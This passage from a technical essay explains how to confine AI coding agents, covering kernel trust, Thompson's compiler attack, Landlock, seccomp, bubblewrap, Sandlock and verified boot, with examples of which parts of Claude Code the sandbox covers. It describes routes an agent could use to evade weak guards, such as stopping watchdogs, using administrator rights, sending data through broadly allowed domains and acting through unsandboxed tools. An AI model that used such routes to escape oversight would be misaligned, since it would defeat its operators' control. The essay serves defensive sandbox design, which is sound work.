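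Something outside the agent still has to enforce that dependence, because an agent could ignore a rule in its own program. In the reference deployment, the software that starts and stops services lets the agent run only while the guard is running, and the guard sits on the only route to the actions it controls. Dobrin and Chmiel assume that the host and the network controls are trustworthy, so their design doesn't protect those layers. They report that the guard refused all 704 attempts to modify a test system's safety-critical core. That is encouraging, but they work for the company that built the guard, and, as Anderson complained about tiger teams, failed attempts don't establish that a system is secure.

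### Why the kernel is a reasonable place to stop

It makes sense to stop at the kernel because control goes only one way, from the kernel to the process. The kernel can suspend a process, end it, or take away its memory, even if the process never makes a system call, because a hardware timer regularly interrupts the running program and returns control to the kernel. An ordinary process has no such power over the kernel and can only make requests of it.

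The kernel also checks requests directed at itself. When the agent tries to stop watchdog A, the kernel decides whether to allow it, and A has no part in the decision, however well Dana wrote it. But when the agent tries to load new code into the kernel or change its own user ID, the kernel itself is the target, and it still decides. A separate guard between the agent and the kernel would be redundant, because the agent's only way in is through a system call, which the kernel already checks. Statement 2 is therefore false of the kernel.

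The kernel can protect itself because it refuses a forbidden request before the request has any effect. A watchdog can't protect itself this way because it acts only after something has stopped its partner, and a stopped watchdog can't restart itself. The processor also helps protect the kernel by keeping the agent out of the kernel's memory.

Another process to monitor the kernel would add little protection. It would get its memory, files and processor time from the kernel, so a corrupted kernel could give it false data or stop it. Protection beneath the kernel makes more sense, and confidential VMs are one attempt to provide it.

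The argument holds only if the kernel's checks work correctly and the agent does not have full administrator rights. On an ordinary Linux machine, an administrator can normally load new code into the kernel, so an agent with those rights could change the kernel that is supposed to restrict it.

Designers don't always make their stopping point clear. *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, a system for recording what agents do. The paper lists PunkGo's core program and the hardware as trusted, and agents, outside tools and the network as untrusted. The core program is called a "kernel", although it is a collection of logging and checking components. The paper doesn't put the operating system on either list, but PunkGo presumably relies on it to keep other processes out of its memory and files, so the operating system belongs among the trusted components.

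### Thompson's objection

Someone could still say that stopping at the kernel is an act of faith, since Dana didn't write her kernel and has never read it. The classic argument that reading it wouldn't be enough comes from Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He starts from the fact that people read source code but computers run executables, which a compiler produces from the source. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version of the compiler compiles the next.

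Thompson gave a harmless example. He wanted the compiler to accept the symbol `\v` for the vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler didn't recognise `\v`, so he first wrote the number 11 into the source code and compiled it. He could then replace the number with `\v`, because the new executable already contained the translation. The source now defined `\v` only in terms of itself, but the number 11 remained in the executable, which added it to every later version it compiled.

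A compiler's executable can therefore contain code that is nowhere in its source. Thompson showed that this code could add a hidden fault to other programs and to new versions of the compiler, and reading every line of source would not reveal it. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used a different tool, or even a processor's microcode, and that such faults become harder to detect at lower levels.

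This applies to Dana's kernel, because a compiler produced the version she runs. Thompson is right that reading source code can't by itself show that an executable is trustworthy. But his argument doesn't support endless guards or circles of guards. If the same compiler built a hundred guards, it could have put the same fault in all of them, much as one user's rights could stop all of Dana's watchdogs. Nobody could meet his standard taken literally, either, because it would require Dana to write even the microcode herself.

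Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, reads Thompson's lecture as a reason to treat important systems as untrustworthy and to put independent technical and procedural limits on what they can do. That is a good argument for sandboxing an agent, but it doesn't settle whether to trust the kernel, because the technical limits are also code that somebody else wrote.

Thompson's attacker controls the compiler before Dana gets her machine, but an agent that can write only to her project directory doesn't have that control. The lecture is therefore a reason for her to doubt the kernel, but not to think that this agent can disable it. An agent whose job is to build compilers or kernels might have similar control, since later agents might run on what it builds.

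### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test of whether a compiler's executable matches its source. The test uses a second compiler because a corrupted compiler can reproduce its own corruption when it recompiles the source.

Let *c*<sub>A</sub> be the executable under test and *s*<sub>A</sub> its published source. Let *s*<sub>P</sub> be the source of its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced it, which is often just an earlier version. Let *c*<sub>T</sub> be the second compiler, and write compile(*s*, *c*) for the result of compiling source *s* with compiler *c*. The test has three steps:

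1. Compile the parent's source with the second compiler: stage1 = compile(*s*<sub>P</sub>, *c*<sub>T</sub>).
2. Use the result to compile the source under test: stage2 = compile(*s*<sub>A</sub>, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with *c*<sub>A</sub>, bit by bit.

The original parent and stage1 probably contain quite different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if both faithfully translate *s*<sub>P</sub>, they should behave the same way and so produce identical output from *s*<sub>A</sub>. In Wheeler's test that output is a compiler, but he compares the situation to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn that program into different executables, but both will print 4.

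Wheeler proved that if the two files match and certain assumptions hold, *c*<sub>A</sub> corresponds to its source. If they don't match, at least one assumption is false, which could mean an attack or just a difference in how the compiler was built. He demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and GCC, a large, widely used C compiler.

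The second compiler may be too slow for Dana to use for everything, or it may lack features she needs. More importantly, as Wheeler points out, relying on it alone would move the problem to that compiler. When she uses it as a check, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in ways that produce the same result. She can repeat the test with other compilers, and the attacker may not know which ones she'll choose.

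Compilers that check each other resemble a circle of watchdogs, but they work better because no single set of rights gives an attacker control over all of them. Their faults may not be completely independent, however. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. He replies that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-perpetuating corruption by accident. The experiment therefore matters for ordinary bugs, but much less for the deliberate change that his method is meant to find.

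For the method to work, Dana needs justified confidence that nothing in the second compiler, the computers she uses, the comparison program or her way of obtaining the files will affect the result. The second compiler has to interpret the parent's source correctly, and the parent has to always produce the same output from the same input. Somebody also has to read the source, because a compiler can match its source perfectly and still be malicious. Unless someone has proved the second compiler and its environment correct, Wheeler considers a successful test closer to legal proof than to mathematical proof.

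He thinks the method could extend to an operating system's kernel and, in principle, to hardware. But it's hard to establish that two chips are identical, and a test of one chip doesn't cover the next, so Dana can reduce what she takes on trust but not eliminate it.

### What makes a good stopping point

Some places to end the regress are still much better than others. The most important property is one-way authority, which means the guard at that point can stop the agent, but the agent can only make requests to the guard. Without one-way authority, the agent can disable even a carefully written guard.

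The guard is more likely to work as intended if it is small, open to inspection and has few reasons to change. Wheeler considers it impractical to compare a compiler's executable with its source by hand, because compilers are too large and complex and change too quickly. Each change can introduce a fault and makes earlier inspections less useful. Each change also requires somebody with the right to install it, and that right must be protected too.

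Dobrin and Chmiel try to limit changes to their guard by building its enforcement functions in at compile time. An operator who wants to add a function has to build and install a new version. Rules that need to change more often are in a separate program, which accepts only certain kinds of change.

| Candidate | One-way authority over the agent? | Small? | Open to inspection? | Few reasons to change? |
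|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog under the agent's user | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linux kernel | Yes, if the agent lacks administrator rights | No | Yes | No: repairs, new devices, new features |
| Processor | Yes | No | Mostly no | Mostly yes, apart from microcode updates |

The watchdog has three of the four properties but is useless as a boundary. The kernel has the essential property but is too large for anyone to examine completely. The processor changes less often, but it is hard to inspect. According to Wheeler, manufacturers often keep a chip's actual layout secret even from its designers. The properties can also conflict with safety, since a kernel that never changed would be easier to inspect but would keep every flaw people had found in it.

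A lower stopping point still requires trust, but in different components. Abdollahi and colleagues put the supervisor in a confidential virtual machine so that it no longer has to trust the host's operating system. Their trusted computing base consists of the hardware, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, including another kernel. The agent has fewer ways to reach these components, but Dana now depends more heavily on whoever made the processor and wrote the firmware.

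### The administrator is part of the root of trust

Abdollahi and colleagues also trust the user to choose the intended policies. No set of safeguards can avoid this, because somebody has to decide what the agent may do. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their design doesn't stop an operator who signs a malicious policy, although outsiders who hold the operator's public key can detect the misuse. They plan to add schemes that require more than one person's approval. This would protect against one dishonest or careless operator, but the system would still depend on the approvers.

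Thompson suggested in the subtitle of his lecture that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting any claim about it. For Dana's server, the people to trust include the kernel's developers, the distributor who compiled it and Dana herself. As administrator, she can install a different kernel, put the agent's account back into a privileged group or start the agent without its Landlock rule. If she types her administrator password into a terminal that the agent controls, the agent can do all of this too.

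## How the kernel confines an agent's process

A Landlock rule protects Dana's files only if the launcher applies it before the agent's code runs. Applying the rule takes a few Linux system calls, and their order matters because each restriction covers only what happens after it.

Suppose the agent on Dana's laptop runs her test suite. Its commands are allowed to write to `/home/dana/project` and a temporary directory, and to read the programs and libraries in `/usr` and a few other places. One of the tests tries to open her SSH key, `/home/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. All of these processes run under Dana's user ID.

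### One command from launch to refusal

The supervisor starts by forking, or copying itself into a child process. Landlock and seccomp restrict the process that invokes them, and that process can't undo the restriction. Without the fork, the supervisor would confine itself along with the agent and might no longer be able to write its log.

The child inherits the supervisor's open files, including the log, so it should close any that the agent shouldn't have. Landlock's file restrictions don't apply to files opened before the sandboxing (Salaün, 2026).

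The child then sets the `no_new_privs` flag. Normally a process can gain rights by running a program such as `sudo`, whose file has the set-user-ID bit. Under `no_new_privs`, such a program runs with only the caller's rights, so `sudo` won't work inside the sandbox even with the correct password. Child processes inherit the flag, and no system call can clear it.

The kernel requires this step before an ordinary process can use Landlock or install a seccomp filter. Otherwise, a process could install a filter that blocks requests to give up root rights but reports them as successful. If the process then started a set-user-ID program, that program might keep running as root after it should have dropped those rights. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that the requirement is meant to keep a filter from applying to a child with more privileges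 than the process that installed it.

The launcher next sets up Landlock, using three kinds of system call. The first creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of access it will control, such as reading, writing and deleting files. The second adds rules, each permitting some of those kinds of access to a directory and everything below it. The third applies the ruleset to the caller. The kernel then denies every listed kind of access unless a rule permits it. With one exception, unlisted kinds of access remain unrestricted. If Dana's launcher left file deletion off the list, the agent could delete any file she can.

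The seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call. The child process could install it before the Landlock rules, but the filter would then have to permit the system calls that set up Landlock.

The child, which has so far run only the supervisor's code, then loads the test runner in place of the supervisor's program. After that, it could run any code. Loading a program replaces the process's memory, but the restrictions remain because the kernel keeps them in its own record of the process.

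When the test tries to open the SSH key, the filter runs first. It allows the call, because tests have to open files. The kernel then finds the file and checks its mode bits, which also allow access, since Dana owns the key. Finally, Landlock looks for a rule on the key or any directory above it (`.ssh`, `dana`, `home` and the root directory). It finds none, so the kernel returns "Permission denied" without opening the file or involving the supervisor.

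### Why the limits bind every descendant

A test runner may start dozens of processes. Each one inherits its parent's restrictions and user ID. Otherwise, the agent could get around its own restrictions by starting an unrestricted child process.

A process can also apply more Landlock rulesets to itself, up to a total of 16. Each one adds a layer, and Salaün explains that the kernel permits an access only if every layer and all the system's other access controls permit it. Let *U* be the set of accesses that the other controls permit, and *L<sub>i</sub>* the set that layer *i* permits. After *n* layers, the process can perform the accesses in

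*E<sub>n</sub>* = *U* ∩ *L*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *L<sub>n</sub>*

Adding another layer gives *E*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *E<sub>n</sub>* ∩ *L*<sub>*n*+1</sub>, which can't be larger than *E<sub>n</sub>*, so the agent gains nothing by calling Landlock again. The agent might enlarge *U*, for example by changing the mode bits on one of Dana's read-only files, but it can still do only what *L*<sub>1</sub>, the layer that the launcher applied, allows. Every child process starts with its parent's layers, so the same limit applies to all the agent's descendants.

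This gives a guarantee for a process *P* with a workspace *W*, the set of files it may change, and a set *R* of files it may only read. Let writes(*P*) be the files that *P* or any descendant opens for writing, creates, deletes or renames after the rules take effect. Let reads(*P*) be the files they open for reading. Then

writes(*P*) ⊆ *W*

reads(*P*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R*

For Dana, *W* is the project and the temporary directory, and *R* is `/usr` and the other places she listed. Her SSH key is in neither, so no descendant of the test runner can open it.

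The guarantee also requires that the agent can't bring outside files into *W*. A file on Linux can have several names, called hard links, so giving the SSH key a second name inside the project would place the key in the workspace. By default, Landlock refuses to link or move a file into a different directory. A ruleset can permit this for chosen directories, but the kernel still refuses if the file would gain access rights in its new location.

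The guarantee covers a file's contents and name, but not its other properties. Salaün lists operations that Landlock can't yet restrict, including changes to a file's mode bits, owner and timestamps. A test running as Dana could make her SSH key readable by every account on the laptop, though the test still couldn't read the key. Running the agent under a separate account would prevent this, because that account wouldn't own the key.

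The guarantee also doesn't cover processes outside the sandbox that act on the agent's requests. If the agent can contact a service with wider rights, the service may read or write files for the agent. Anthropic's example is Docker, a program for running containers. Access to the socket through which Docker accepts requests effectively gives access to the whole host.

Landlock can restrict some of this contact. A sandboxed process can trace another process only if that process is under at least the same restrictions. Newer versions can also prevent a sandboxed process from signalling processes outside the sandbox, so an agent running under Dana's user ID could no longer stop a watchdog that she started separately.

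The available restrictions also depend on the kernel's version. The first two versions of Landlock's interface can't block truncation, so an agent might empty a file that it isn't allowed to open for writing. Salaün encourages developers to check the interface's version and apply whatever restrictions it supports. The sandbox in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead requires version 6 of the interface, which arrived with Linux 6.12, and won't run with older versions.

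Salaün's approach makes sense for a photo viewer that protects itself against its own bugs, because partial protection is better than none. Wang and Zheng's approach suits agents better, because Dana may have been relying on the sandbox when she turned off approval prompts.

### What each mechanism can express

Landlock and seccomp are only two of the mechanisms that agent sandboxes use. The table compares the rules that each of the main ones can express on its own.

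| Mechanism | What the decision depends on | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The owner, group and mode bits of each file | Different limits for two tasks under one account |
| Landlock | Directory trees, port numbers, some contact between processes | Host names, or an exception inside a permitted directory |
| seccomp | The number of the system call and its simple arguments | Limits on particular file names |
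| Namespaces, set up with bubblewrap | Which files, processes and network connections are visible | A list of permitted websites |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | A profile of permitted operations, paths and connections | Limits on what a permitted connection carries |
| Restricted token and access lists (Windows) | The identities in the process's token and the list attached to each object | Network destinations |

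Landlock rules can only permit access. Within one layer, a rule for a file or any directory above it is enough to permit access to that file, so a rule for a directory can't have exceptions inside it. Dana therefore has to express "never write to /etc" as a list of all the places where the agent may write. To open her whole home directory except `.ssh`, she would have to list everything else in it and update the list whenever she added a directory.

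Landlock's network rules use port numbers, so a rule that permits TCP port 443, the usual port for secure websites, permits every website that uses that port. Landlock had no rules for UDP, another common way of sending network data, until version 10 of its interface. Wang and Zheng's test machine ran Linux 6.18, which had version 7, so it had no UDP rules.

When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address where the file's name is stored. A seccomp filter can't follow that address, so it can allow or refuse opening files in general but can't single out a particular file. Filters are more useful for blocking system calls that a test suite doesn't need, such as mounting a disk or loading code into the kernel, so that the agent can't reach flaws in those parts of the kernel.

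The Linux kernel documentation describes system call filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes, and says that filtering itself "isn't a sandbox". It also warns that the same system call number can refer to different calls under different calling conventions, so a filter has to check which convention the program is using.

Namespaces change what a process can see. Bubblewrap is a small program that gives a command its own file tree, containing only the directories the launcher specifies, each either read-only or writable. If the launcher leaves out `.ssh`, the directory doesn't exist in that tree. A network namespace similarly limits a process's network connections. In Claude Code on Linux, according to Anthropic, each sandboxed command has a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox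 that checks each requested host name against a list. Tools that can't use a proxy, such as plain `ssh` and most database drivers, can't connect even to permitted hosts.

Salaün objects that namespaces weren't designed for access control, and that their complexity can cause security problems, especially when untrusted processes can create them. A process that creates a user namespace has all of an administrator's powers inside it, so it can reach parts of the kernel that an ordinary process can't. Ubuntu 24.04 restricts the creation of user namespaces by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends exempting bubblewrap with a security profile rather than lifting the restriction for every program.

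Salaün wrote Landlock, so he isn't neutral, but the exposure he describes is real. Even so, both Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap on Linux. Namespaces work well for coarse restrictions such as removing the network. A launcher can combine them with seccomp and Landlock, which can now also restrict the creation of further namespaces.

Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, enforces a profile of permitted operations without giving the process its own view of the machine. In Claude Code, it blocks all network connections except those to the proxy. It also blocks Apple Events, the messages that macOS applications use to control each other. A setting can allow them, but Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands could then launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

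On Windows, each process has an access token, which lists its user, groups and privileges. Each file has an access list that specifies what particular identities may do with it. A restricted token is a copy with fewer privileges and, optionally, a second list of identities. If there is a second list, the kernel checks the file's access list against each list of identities, and both checks have to succeed. A launcher can add a special identity to both the workspace's access list and the token's second list. The agent can then use the workspace but not Dana's other files, unless their access lists also allow that identity. Because the permissions are stored with the files, the launcher has to change them and undo the changes afterwards. It also needs something else, such as a firewall, to limit network access.

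OpenAI provides a native Windows sandbox for Codex. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs commands on Windows without a sandbox unless the user works inside WSL2, Windows' built-in Linux environment.

### Rules that depend on what happens at run time

Dana can't state every rule before a command starts. Installing packages needs the network, but running the tests afterwards may not. The kernel can enforce the limits for either stage, but a fixed ruleset has no rule for when to switch between them. She might also want to allow access to one website, or let the agent read from it but not send anything.

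Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to enforce rules like these. It needs no administrator rights, and it checks each rule at the earliest point where the rule can be decided reliably. Landlock limits access to directories, TCP ports and other processes, while seccomp blocks system calls that are always forbidden. The kernel enforces these rules without involving the supervisor.

For rules that depend on run-time values, the seccomp filter suspends the system call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can refuse the call, let it continue, or carry out the operation itself and return the result. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation. The child process waits until the supervisor is ready before loading the agent's command, so no untrusted code runs without the supervisor.

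Stopping this supervisor doesn't free the agent from its restrictions. In a demonstration in the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the supervisor exits while the program it supervises keeps running. The program's next system call that the supervisor would have handled fails with the error "Function not implemented". The Landlock rules also stay in force because they don't depend on the supervisor.

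The supervisor mainly controls network access. Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps using that address, so a later change to the name's address can't send the agent somewhere else. Dana can also restrict requests by type and page, and Sandlock then passes the traffic through a local proxy that reads each request. The proxy can read encrypted requests only if the agent's programs accept a certificate from the sandbox. Otherwise, Sandlock controls only where the requests go.

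A developer can also supply a function that Sandlock calls when certain events occur, such as a new program starting. Dana's function could remove network access when the package installer finishes and the test runner starts. It could also check for particular program names, but Wang and Zheng warn that a name is only a signal, because hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. The protection comes from the limits that the function tightens in response.

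Sandlock can also hold back the agent's file changes until the command ends, so that Dana can inspect them before keeping or discarding them. It can't do the same for data sent over the network.

Another feature divides a task into stages with different rights. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage reads a private file and passes the text to a second stage, which converts it to capitals. The second stage can't open the file, so someone who took control of that stage would get only the text it had received.

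This could help against prompt injection. A stage that reads untrusted web pages could have no network access, while another stage fetches the pages. But Sandlock doesn't check the text that passes between stages, so a planted instruction could still reach the next stage. The developer also has to divide the task sensibly.

### The check-then-use race

A supervisor that checks run-time values can make a mistake that a seccomp filter can't. When a program asks to connect to a server, it gives the kernel a location in its own memory where the server's address is stored. The supervisor can read that memory, so a simple design might work like this:

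1. The agent's program asks to connect, and the kernel suspends the thread that made the request. A thread is one of the sequences of instructions that a process can run at the same time.
2. The supervisor reads the server's address, finds it on the list of permitted destinations, and tells the kernel to continue.
3. The kernel reads the address again, from the same place in memory, and connects.

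Another thread of the same program can still be running, and it can change the address between the second and third steps. The policy requires the kernel to use a permitted address, but the supervisor has checked only the address it read, and nothing ensures that the two are the same.

A Linux manual page warns that programmers must not use these notifications to make security policy decisions. Taken literally, this rules out Sandlock's approach. But the warning is based on the race, which can occur only if the original call continues after the check. The same page describes performing calls on another process's behalf as the intended use.

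Sandlock does this for network calls. The supervisor copies the address into its own memory and checks the copy. It then duplicates the program's socket (the program's end of the connection) and uses the duplicate to connect to the address it checked. The original call never runs. If another thread changes the address in the program's memory, the supervisor's copy doesn't change, so *a*<sub>2</sub> always equals *a*<sub>1</sub>. The supervisor also confirms that the program is still waiting, because the kernel can reuse a process ID after a process ends.

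The method doesn't work when the agent starts a program, because the new program has to replace the memory of the process that made the call. The supervisor can't do that for another process, so it has to let the original call continue. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that could change the call's arguments before it reads them. If the system doesn't allow this, Sandlock refuses the call.

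Freezing is more fragile because the supervisor has to find every process that shares the memory. But Wang and Zheng have Landlock enforce restrictions on file paths, so less depends on freezing. If the supervisor read the wrong arguments, Dana's function might tighten the limits too late, but the limits already in the kernel would still apply.

### What Sandlock costs and what it trusts

Startup speed matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock adds about 5 ms to the start of a command, bringing the total to about 6 ms. They list about 300 ms for rootless Docker, which runs without administrator rights. But their own benchmark used ordinary Docker, which took about 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly 250 ms.

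Wang's employer publishes Sandlock, and all the measurements come from one workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory. The start-up times are medians of 20 runs of a command that just prints text. A gap this large would probably appear on another machine too, but its size could be quite different.

Commands that stay within the kernel's rules run at almost full speed. The database program Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it. But when the supervisor had to handle every message, the median time to send a small message and get a reply rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This delay is negligible when an agent calls a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second to reply.

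Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused the right operations, and it passed all ten. The checks included trying to read a forbidden file, contact a host that wasn't on the list and start too many processes. They show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but they didn't test deliberate attempts to defeat the sandbox.

Sandlock assumes it can trust the host's kernel, its own supervisor, and the program that runs the agent and uses Sandlock to start commands. Its threat model excludes flaws in the kernel, attackers who already have privileges on the machine, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing), and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines instead when mutually hostile users share one machine.

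The supervisor and the rest of Sandlock together have about 7,000 lines of code, a tiny amount compared with the kernel. But the supervisor has Dana's full rights and reads data that the agent controls, so a bug in it could be serious. This is another reason to have the kernel enforce every rule it can.

Trusting the agent's own program is a larger assumption. That program reads the model's output and decides which commands to run and with what limits. Sandlock's usual mode confines only those commands, so it has no effect if a planted instruction gets the program to act through its own code instead of starting a command. The program can also apply Landlock rules to itself after it starts, but the supervisor's checks aren't available then.

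### Which parts of an agent are inside

Claude Code shows how much this can matter. Its sandbox covers the shell commands that Claude runs and the processes those commands start. Anthropic lists what runs outside it:

- the built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages
- hooks, which are commands that the user has set to run automatically at certain points
- local tool servers, which are separate programs that offer the model extra functions
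- various helper programs, such as the ones that analyse source code for the editor

The built-in tools follow Claude Code's permission rules, and the other programs on the list run with the user's full access. The sandbox settings don't apply to either group, so if Dana blocks sandboxed commands from reading her SSH key, the built-in reading tool can still open it unless a permission rule also forbids that. Her list of permitted websites doesn't limit the web-fetching tool.

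Let *C* be the processes inside the sandbox and *O* the agent's processes outside it. For the agent as a whole,

writes(agent) = writes(*C*) ∪ writes(*O*)

The kernel guarantees that writes(*C*) ⊆ *W*. But if *O* includes a tool server with Dana's full access, writes(agent) could include any file she can change. A stronger sandbox around *C* wouldn't prevent this. The strength scores in Fahmy's taxonomy have the same limitation, because a 3 for kernel-enforced file limits describes only the processes under those limits.

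Leaving the built-in file tools outside the sandbox is easier to defend than leaving tool servers outside it, because Anthropic wrote the file tools and each does one narrow job. A tool server may come from anyone and can run whatever code its author chose. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as the commands Codex starts.

Even for *C*, the guarantee depends on which files are in each set. Claude Code's default settings allow writing only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds, excluding some protected files, but they allow reading almost the whole computer. *R* then contains nearly every file that Dana can read, so reads(*C*) ⊆ *W* ∪ *R* is true but protects very little. Anthropic points out that the default allows reading credential files, and that the user has to list the ones to protect.

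Network limits matter more when *R* is this large, because they may be all that keeps a key from leaving the machine. Claude Code's proxy normally allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the client supplies, and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can therefore let data out, as Claude Cowork's filter did.

To confine every part of the agent, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program. The outer boundary must then allow everything any part of the agent needs, including the connection to the model. A test suite doesn't need that connection, so Dana should keep the tighter sandbox for shell commands inside the outer one if the two can run together.

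## Signed programs and verified start-up

Suppose Dana gave her agent administrator rights to fix a driver problem and removed them the next day. The file permissions on her laptop look right again, and the agent's account can't write to the kernel or the supervisor's program. But permissions only control what happens while the system that enforces them is running properly. She can't tell from them whether the kernel and supervisor on her disk are still the ones she installed.

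Verified start-up deals with this by checking each piece of software before it runs. The machine's built-in software, called firmware, checks the boot loader, a small program that finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader checks the kernel, and the kernel can check programs and system files.

### Signatures, measurements and attestation

These checks all use a hash, a short value computed from a file's bytes. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

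The publisher of a program computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that hash, and can recompute the hash to confirm that the program's bytes haven't changed.

A measurement is a hash that the system records before it runs a component. PCs usually keep measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or an equivalent inside the processor. Software can't set the TPM's registers to a value of its choice. It can only extend a register, which combines the old value *r* with a new measurement *m*:

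*r*<sub>new</sub> = H(*r*<sub>old</sub> ∥ *m*)

H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two values end to end. The start-up registers return to their initial values only when the machine restarts. If somebody alters Dana's boot loader, the firmware measures the altered version before running it. The boot loader can then record a false measurement for the kernel, but it can't remove its own hash or find a further measurement that brings the register back to the expected value.

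Attestation is a signed statement of these measurements. Another computer sends the TPM a fresh random number, and the TPM signs the number together with the register values. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement. The other computer also needs a list of acceptable values, which change when the kernel is updated.

A signature check can block altered code from starting, while a measurement only records that the code started. The check protects Dana even if nobody is watching, but it accepts anything that an approved publisher has ever signed, including old versions with known flaws. A measurement would reveal the old version, but that helps only if somebody acts on it. Some systems combine the two by having the TPM release the disk's encryption key only when the registers hold the expected values, so an altered system may start but can't read the disk.

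### From the firmware to the kernel

Under a standard called UEFI Secure Boot, a PC's firmware stores a list of keys and hashes that it accepts and another list that it rejects, and it runs a boot loader only if the two lists permit it. Most PCs come with Microsoft's keys, so Linux distributors usually ask Microsoft to sign a small first loader called shim, which contains the distributor's own key. That key is then used to check the main boot loader and the kernel.

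Many distributions also put the kernel into a "lockdown" mode when Secure Boot is on. The kernel then blocks unsigned modules and other direct ways of changing its code, even for root. If Secure Boot was on during the agent's afternoon as administrator, the agent couldn't have replaced the kernel with its own, because the computer would have refused to start it.

It could have replaced the supervisor, though. On an ordinary Linux laptop, Secure Boot's chain of checks ends at about the kernel. It doesn't cover programs on the disk, and many installations don't even check the temporary file system that the kernel uses early in start-up.

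On some machines, the processor checks the firmware at the start of the chain against a key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. Nothing else in the machine checks the processor, so it is a root of trust in the narrow sense.

### From the kernel to the supervisor's files

Linux can extend the chain to the disk with dm-verity, which checks a whole read-only partition. *dm-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives an example with 32,768 data blocks of 4,096 bytes each, or 128 MiB. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block. The hashes of all the data blocks fill 256 blocks, the hashes of those fill two more, and the hashes of those two go into a single root block. The root hash is computed from the root block and a fixed extra value called a salt.

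When a program reads a data block, the kernel needs at most three blocks of hashes to check it against the root hash. To hide a change to a data block, an attacker would also have to change its hash, which changes the hash of the block containing it, and so on up to the root. According to the documentation, there is "no other authenticity beyond this point", so the root hash has to come from a source that earlier links in the start-up chain have checked, such as a verified kernel command line. The kernel can also require the root hash to be signed with a key it already accepts.

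By default, a read that fails the check returns an error. An administrator can instead tell the kernel to log the corruption and let the read succeed. Another option saves work by checking each data block only the first time the kernel reads it from the disk, but this misses later changes to the block while the system is running.

If Dana kept the supervisor on such a partition, she would have to prepare a new image and root hash for every update. That suits phones and appliances better than a developer's laptop.

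Linux's fs-verity can protect a single file on a writable disk. It builds a hash tree for the file and makes its contents permanently read-only, whatever its mode bits allow. But anyone with the right permissions can still rename or delete the file and put another in its place. The Linux kernel documentation's *fsverity.rst* therefore describes fs-verity on its own as protection against accidental corruption. To catch deliberate changes, something must also check that the file's hash has been approved.

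The kernel can check an fs-verity file's signature whenever a program opens it, but *fs-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that this doesn't stop someone from swapping two signed files. If the supervisor and a text editor both have valid signatures, someone could give the editor the supervisor's file name and it would still pass the check.

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can add a file's hash to a list of measurements. It can also refuse a file that has no valid signature stored with it, a check called appraisal. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a newer alternative, allows or refuses a program according to properties such as whether it comes from a dm-verity partition. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, the original aim was a locked-down system with strong guarantees about its code and critical data files.

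A developer's laptop rarely fits that description, because developers like Dana compile and run new programs all day. If she suspected after that afternoon that the supervisor had been changed, it would probably be best to reinstall the system from separate media, because the tools on the same disk that would check the supervisor might have been changed too.

### Protected files and processes on macOS and Windows

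Macs extend the chain further by default. On Macs with Apple's own processors, code in read-only memory starts a series of signature checks that leads to the kernel, and the operating system's files are on a read-only volume sealed with a hash tree. System Integrity Protection prevents root from changing protected system files or attaching a debugger to Apple's protected programs. Turning it off requires restarting the Mac in recovery mode, so an agent that gained administrator rights couldn't disable it from the running system.

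System Integrity Protection mainly covers Apple's own software, so a supervisor that Dana installs doesn't get the same protection. The supervisor's developer can sign it, and macOS checks signed code as it loads. The developer can also opt into the "hardened runtime", which blocks many ways of injecting code into the process.

But macOS doesn't limit Dana to programs from known developers. Macs with Apple's processors require a signature on all native code, and the compiler tools automatically add one that doesn't identify the developer. A program the agent just compiled therefore has a valid signature, which shows only that the code hasn't changed since it was signed.

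Windows gives extra protection to security programs from other companies. Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* describes protected services, which Windows 8.1 introduced because malware often tries to disable anti-malware software first. During start-up, Windows starts the anti-malware company's driver before other third-party drivers, and that driver can keep unknown ones from starting, according to Microsoft's *Overview of Early Launch AntiMalware*. Datto's *Understanding EDR and AV tamper protection* explains that Windows then loads only trusted code into the company's protected service and shields the service even from processes with administrator rights.

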